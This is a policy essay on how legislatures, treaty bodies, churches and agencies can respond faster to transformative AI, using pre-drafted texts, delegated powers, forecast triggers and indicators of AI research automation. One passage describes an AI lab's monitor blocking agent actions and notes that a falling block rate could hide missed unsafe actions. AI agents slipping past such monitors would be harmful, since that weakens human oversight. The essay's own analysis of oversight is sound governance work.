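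Any of these institutions can also lose credibility if it ties its position to an early date and the date passes without the predicted change. Ord warns against naming a single year for this reason. He expects some loss of credibility as early as 2027, because many news reports treated the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration. A statute still binds people who no longer believe the forecast behind it, but a church resolution or a voluntary standard works only while people respect the body that issued it. Churches and standards bodies therefore have the most to lose from naming a year, and they should justify their actions by the whole range of plausible dates.

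## How can institutions prepare to respond faster?

In the historical cases, writing the rules was seldom the slowest stage. Britain's inquiry into embryo research reported after two years, and ministers then took six more to settle the matter. The main duties in the EU's AI Act will apply three and a half years after it was signed. An institution that wants to respond faster should first find out which stage delays it most, because each way of saving time shortens a different stage.

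### Texts drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement on AI close to impossible for now. They think a crisis could briefly make one possible. Governments would then have no time to negotiate from scratch, so they should write the treaty beforehand.

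Their precedent concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and turned out to warm the climate. In 2009, the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed a text to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol. China and India resisted for years. In November 2015 governments agreed to negotiate an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, eleven months later.

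A draft is most useful if its scope and main obligations are already fixed but its parts are separate, so that negotiators can pick the ones that fit the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues also want it to rely on existing enforcement bodies. Governments could agree on "red lines" in advance as well. For example, evidence that AI was helping someone design a biological weapon would start a procedure for sharing threat reports.

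But a draft has no effect until governments want it, which took about six years for the HFC text. A crisis doesn't guarantee that they will. Governments cooperated after the financial crash of 2008, which hurt all the major powers at once, in a field with working institutions and experts whom officials trusted. Covid-19 was a larger emergency, but governments blamed one another, disputed the science and built little that lasted. An AI accident that harmed one country, or that each government blamed on a rival's company, would probably lead to a response like the one to Covid-19.

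### Powers delegated in advance

An agency that already has the legal power it needs doesn't have to wait for the legislature. In 2004 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, authorise unapproved ones during a declared emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorisation of their Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it three weeks later. The FDA gave full approval in August 2021.

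No American agency has a comparable power over advanced AI. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that legislatures should create systems for making rules as well as the rules themselves. Her *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes registers of frontier models and of autonomous AI agents, and a market in which private companies compete to supply regulatory services. With a register, an agency would at least know whom to contact in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues go further, proposing that national AI safety institutes have formal duties in a crisis, with trigger conditions set in advance and democratic oversight.

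The FDA's record also shows the drawback of powers to act quickly, which is that officials can use them when the evidence is bad. In March 2020, after President Trump had praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, the agency authorised it for Covid-19 patients. It withdrew the authorisation in June, having concluded that the drug was unlikely to work.

### Amendments that take effect unless states object

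Most treaty amendments bind a state only after it ratifies them, so governments can block a change by doing nothing. The 1960 treaty on safety at sea had this problem. Two-thirds of its parties had to accept each amendment, and too few did so in reasonable time. A new treaty in 1974 reversed the rule, so an amendment now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage do. Governments used this rule for the ship and port security measures they adopted in December 2002, after the attacks of September 2001. The measures took effect in July 2004.

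That is about nineteen months, only slightly less than the median for ordinary treaties. The method's main advantage is that the date is certain, so an amendment can't wait decades to take effect, as the nuclear test ban treaty has.

States can still refuse amendments. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations work in a similar way. Its members amended them in June 2024, but the United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, two months before they took effect for other countries. This approach also requires an existing treaty, and the United States and China have none that limits the training of AI.

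### Expiry and review clauses

Legislators may accept a law sooner if it will expire automatically, because its opponents know they will get another vote. Parliament passed Britain's Coronavirus Act, which was more than 300 pages long, in six days in March 2020. The Act expired after two years, and the Commons had to vote every six months on keeping it. Ministers could move that fast partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic after an emergency exercise in 2016.

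The reviews were cursory. In September 2020 MPs had ninety minutes to debate the Act and could only keep or reject its temporary powers as a whole. They kept them by 330 votes to 24. Reviews work better if somebody has to publish an evaluation first and legislators can drop individual provisions. ISO builds a similar check into its fast-track specifications, which lapse after six years at most.

### AI help with drafting

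In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance that would stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The model produced the text within seconds, but the council still had to schedule, discuss and vote on it.

Language models can now handle longer work. They did most of the drafting of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report still misdescribes what a well-known survey asked AI researchers. People also make such mistakes without AI, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it shows that people who know the subject still need to check the work. An institution writing rules for AI companies also has a conflict of interest to manage if one of those companies supplies its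 drafting tool.

The main drawback of using AI to speed up drafting is that drafting takes up little of the total time. If AI had halved the two years that Britain's embryo inquiry took, the law would have come after about seven years instead of eight. AI would help more where experts spend years on successive versions, as standards committees do, but even there much of the time is spent settling objections.

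### Triggers fixed in advance

These methods shorten a response once it has begun. An institution can also decide in advance when to begin by setting a trigger, which is a probability or an observable event at which it will take a specified step.

The Red Cross uses triggers for disaster aid. It used to raise most of its money after a flood, when television was covering it. Under forecast-based financing, a national society writes a plan that names a forecast, a probability, a list of actions and a budget. Once the forecast passes that probability, staff can spend the money and start work without another meeting. The Uganda Red Cross tried this in November 2015, when it handed out water purification tablets and other supplies in a flood-prone district based on a river forecast.

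Planners can set a lower probability threshold for distributing purification tablets, which are cheap and can be used later, than for moving families out of their homes. Setting these thresholds in advance lets planners apply the cost-loss rule once, before they are under pressure.

The method works for floods because forecasters can check their model against years of river levels, and because the forecast comes early enough for staff to finish the job. Forecasts of transformative AI can't be checked against a comparable record. An institution can test the second condition by comparing how much warning a trigger gives with how long it needs to act. Some triggers give slow institutions too little time.

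### RAND's indicators and where they stand

Sarma and colleagues say planners should rethink long timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Companies have since published figures relevant to both developments.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks in METR's test that take a human expert 12 hours. The 95 per cent interval for that 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had almost run out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. By April the estimate was roughly 17 hours, according to the science-communication group Globaia, though METR flags anything above 16 as less reliable. If the estimate kept growing tenfold a year, as it did in early 2026, it would reach 80 hours,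 or two working weeks, in December 2026. At the slower pace before 2024, threefold a year, it would reach 80 hours in September 2027.

Agents' performance inside a company looks less impressive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. They did well at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). Agents can do more when people direct them. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had its "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks,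 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, but it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's figures are relevant to the other indicator. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then studied how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level at which AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

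| RAND's indicator | Measure | Latest figure | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiweek software projects by AI alone | METR's software test, half of attempts succeed | About 17 hours, April 2026 | No |
| Multiweek software projects by AI alone | OpenAI's research tasks of 4 to 8 hours, done unaided | 35%, October 2026 | No |
| Over half of AI research automated | Anthropic's work in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90%, August 2026 | Yes |
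| Over half of AI research automated | Anthropic's work that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | No |
| Over half of AI research automated | Anthropic's work that Claude does with full autonomy | None, August 2026 | No |

Whether AI has automated half of AI research therefore depends on what "automated" means. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, so a trigger based on code would already have been met. The 26 per cent is the nearest match to RAND's phrase, "substantially automated", and it was under 1 per cent in February. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will pass half in February 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve through the same two figures, as the spread of many new technologies does, it will pass half in late October 2026.

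Institutions shouldn't tie a trigger to a number that a company can stop publishing. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from the companies themselves, and Claude graded its own work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Outside inspection has helped only partly. METR could not publish most of its evidence about Anthropic, and Globaia notes that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor such figures.

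Even accurate figures can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's AI agents tried to take more than a billion actions in August, and its monitoring system blocked about 20,000 of them, or 0.002 per cent. A fall in that rate could mean that the agents had become safer or that the monitor was missing more unsafe actions.

### Why RAND warns against trip wires

Sarma and colleagues advise against indicators that trigger a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments. The figures from Anthropic support this caution, since the share of its research that counts as automated is over 90 per cent, 26 per cent or zero, depending on the definition.

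A purely advisory indicator has the opposite fault, because officials can note it and do nothing. A sensible compromise is to make the meeting automatic and leave the decision open. Liu proposes something like this for warehouse robots. A review would start if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. Liu calls these thresholds illustrative, expects companies to game some indicators, and recommends outside verification and regular revision. Until governments collect better data, rough signs such as notices of workforce reductions would have to do.

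A legislature might require a named committee to meet within thirty days if two independent evaluators report that AI leads more than half of the research at any leading company. At that meeting, the committee would have to vote on whether to bring forward a bill it had already drafted. This rule specifies what is measured, the threshold, who measures it, and what happens next. It also needs a fixed date, say two years away, on which the committee must meet even if the evaluators haven't reported that the threshold has been passed.

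Such a trigger comes far too late to start a statute from nothing. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027. On their forecast, a signal in early 2027 would give less than a year's warning, while the median statute took 6.4 years. Observable events can therefore trigger steps that take weeks or months, but the institution has to start anything slower based on a forecast probability, long before there is anything to observe.

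### A three-step plan

An institution can divide its response into small, reversible steps, drafted positions, and binding decisions. The small steps include naming someone responsible, training staff and tracking indicators. A drafted position is a text that the institution has consulted on but not adopted, such as a bill, a proposed church teaching or the first draft of a standard. Because the three take such different amounts of money and effort, each needs its own trigger.

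The trigger is again *K*/*V*, where *K* is the cost of starting two years early and *V* is the value of having that step finished when AI arrives. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Years needed | *K* | *V* | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reversible work | 1 | £1 million | £50 million | 2% |
| Drafted position | 3 | £10 million | £200 million | 5% |
| Binding decision | 6 | £400 million | £4 billion | 10% |

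Forecaster A, who expects AI soon, and forecaster B, who expects it late, then give these chances that an institution would be ready if it started now but late if it started in two years.

| Step | Trigger | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reversible work | 2% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Drafted position | 5% | 17.5% | 4% | 10.75% |
| Binding decision | 10% | 3.5% | 5% | 4.25% |

The cheap work meets its threshold for starting under both A's and B's forecasts, so the institution can begin it without deciding who is right. Drafting meets its threshold under A's forecast and the pooled one but falls just short under B's. The binding decision doesn't meet its threshold under any of the three.

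If the institution already had a finished draft and needed only two more years to adopt it, the pooled chance would be 14 per cent, and the binding decision would pass its trigger too. Drafting is therefore worth more than its own row shows, because it lets the institution make that decision in time for earlier dates.

Institutions will need to adapt the plan. A study group is inexpensive and reversible for a parliament, but Paul VI's commission on contraception weakened the teaching it was studying, so a church might begin with staff training or guidelines for its own hospitals. Institutions should also recalculate the probabilities every year. In a year like 2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward sharply, a step that wasn't justified in January could be justified by December.

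### An assembly that meets every four years

Fixed meeting schedules can turn a short delay into a long one. Suppose an assembly meets every four years, its next meeting is in two years, and its committees need all of that time to prepare a decision. If they start now, the assembly can decide at that meeting, but even a short delay would push the decision to the following one, six years from now.

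| Outcome | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late even if it starts now | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| In time only if it starts now | 35% | 8% | 21.5% |
| In time even if it misses the cycle | 15% | 90% | 52.5% |

The middle row shows the chance that AI arrives between the second year and the sixth. The pooled chance is 21.5 per cent, so the assembly should start now unless doing so costs more than about a fifth of what being ready is worth. If starting now adds £1 million to the cost of preparation, being ready has to be worth only about £4.7 million to justify starting now, or £12.5 million on B's forecast.

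A body that could decide at any time would lose much less by starting late. If it needed two years, as the assembly does, and started three months late, the pooled chance that the delay mattered would be under 2 per cent. For the assembly, that chance is 21.5 per cent if the three months make it miss the deadline for its agenda.

Starting now doesn't guarantee a decision at the next meeting. If there is an even chance that the delegates will postpone the question, the benefit falls by half, to 10.75 per cent, which still justifies any modest cost. Meetings can also be delayed. The United Methodist Church's General Conference normally meets every four years, but the pandemic pushed its 2020 session back to 2024. An assembly can prepare for such delays by authorising a standing committee to issue an interim position between meetings, which the next full session can confirm or overturn. Members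 may pay less attention to a committee's position, but on an urgent question it is usually better than having none.

### Are slow steps still worth funding?

Jurkovic (2026) would regard most of this as too slow. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on 13 November, he thinks the median date for superintelligence could be early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. He argues that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to make its AI safe, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or sharp slowdown within six to twelve months of publication. In his view, most non-technical people working on AI safety are pursuing plans that can't produce results by then, and they should switch.

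He recommends three kinds of advocacy. People could press the AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, lobby California for a law or an executive order, or lobby in Washington if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He favours having outside technical experts do work that a pause would need, such as measuring how far AI has automated AI research and how companies allocate computing power.

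Even acting through California would leave little time. The state took two years to get from its first frontier AI bill to SB 53. A bill introduced in January 2027 could reach the governor by the autumn, but it would ordinarily not take effect until 1 January 2028, more than thirteen months after Jurkovic wrote. An urgency statute can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. An executive order would be quicker, but a governor can also revoke it quickly.

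Jurkovic's own forecasts are a good argument for keeping some slow work going, because they have moved in both directions. An institution that cancelled a six-year project each time a forecast shortened might never finish one. The first version of his earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, gave 2027 as his median for AGI. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the real world less than he expected. On 17 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he moved it back to about the end of 2027.

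His argument is much stronger as a guide to where the next hour of effort should go. Suppose someone gives A's forecast 90 per cent of the weight. For a step that takes one year, there is then a 34 per cent chance that it will be finished in time if started now but too late if started in two years. For a step that takes ten years, the chance is 1.5 per cent. With equal weights, the figures are 20 and 3.5 per cent. If the two steps cost the same and are equally valuable when finished, the quick one is far better in both cases. Sarma and colleagues likewise advise prioritising whatever can be done quickly, because many preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

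But the advice is for individuals who can change jobs. A canon lawyer or an expert on concrete standards may have little to offer in lobbying an AI company, and a parliament's drafting office can't take up advocacy. Newcomers will also run out of useful work on the quick projects sooner than on the slow ones, because far fewer people are drafting church teaching or treaty clauses on advanced AI.

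A successful pause in AI development would make slow preparatory work, such as drafting laws, more valuable. The pause would be meant to give time for safety research and for society to adapt, and governments would have to use it to decide the terms for resuming development. By the end of a two-year pause, a legislature that began with a finished draft could have passed it, while one that started from nothing would still be years from a statute.
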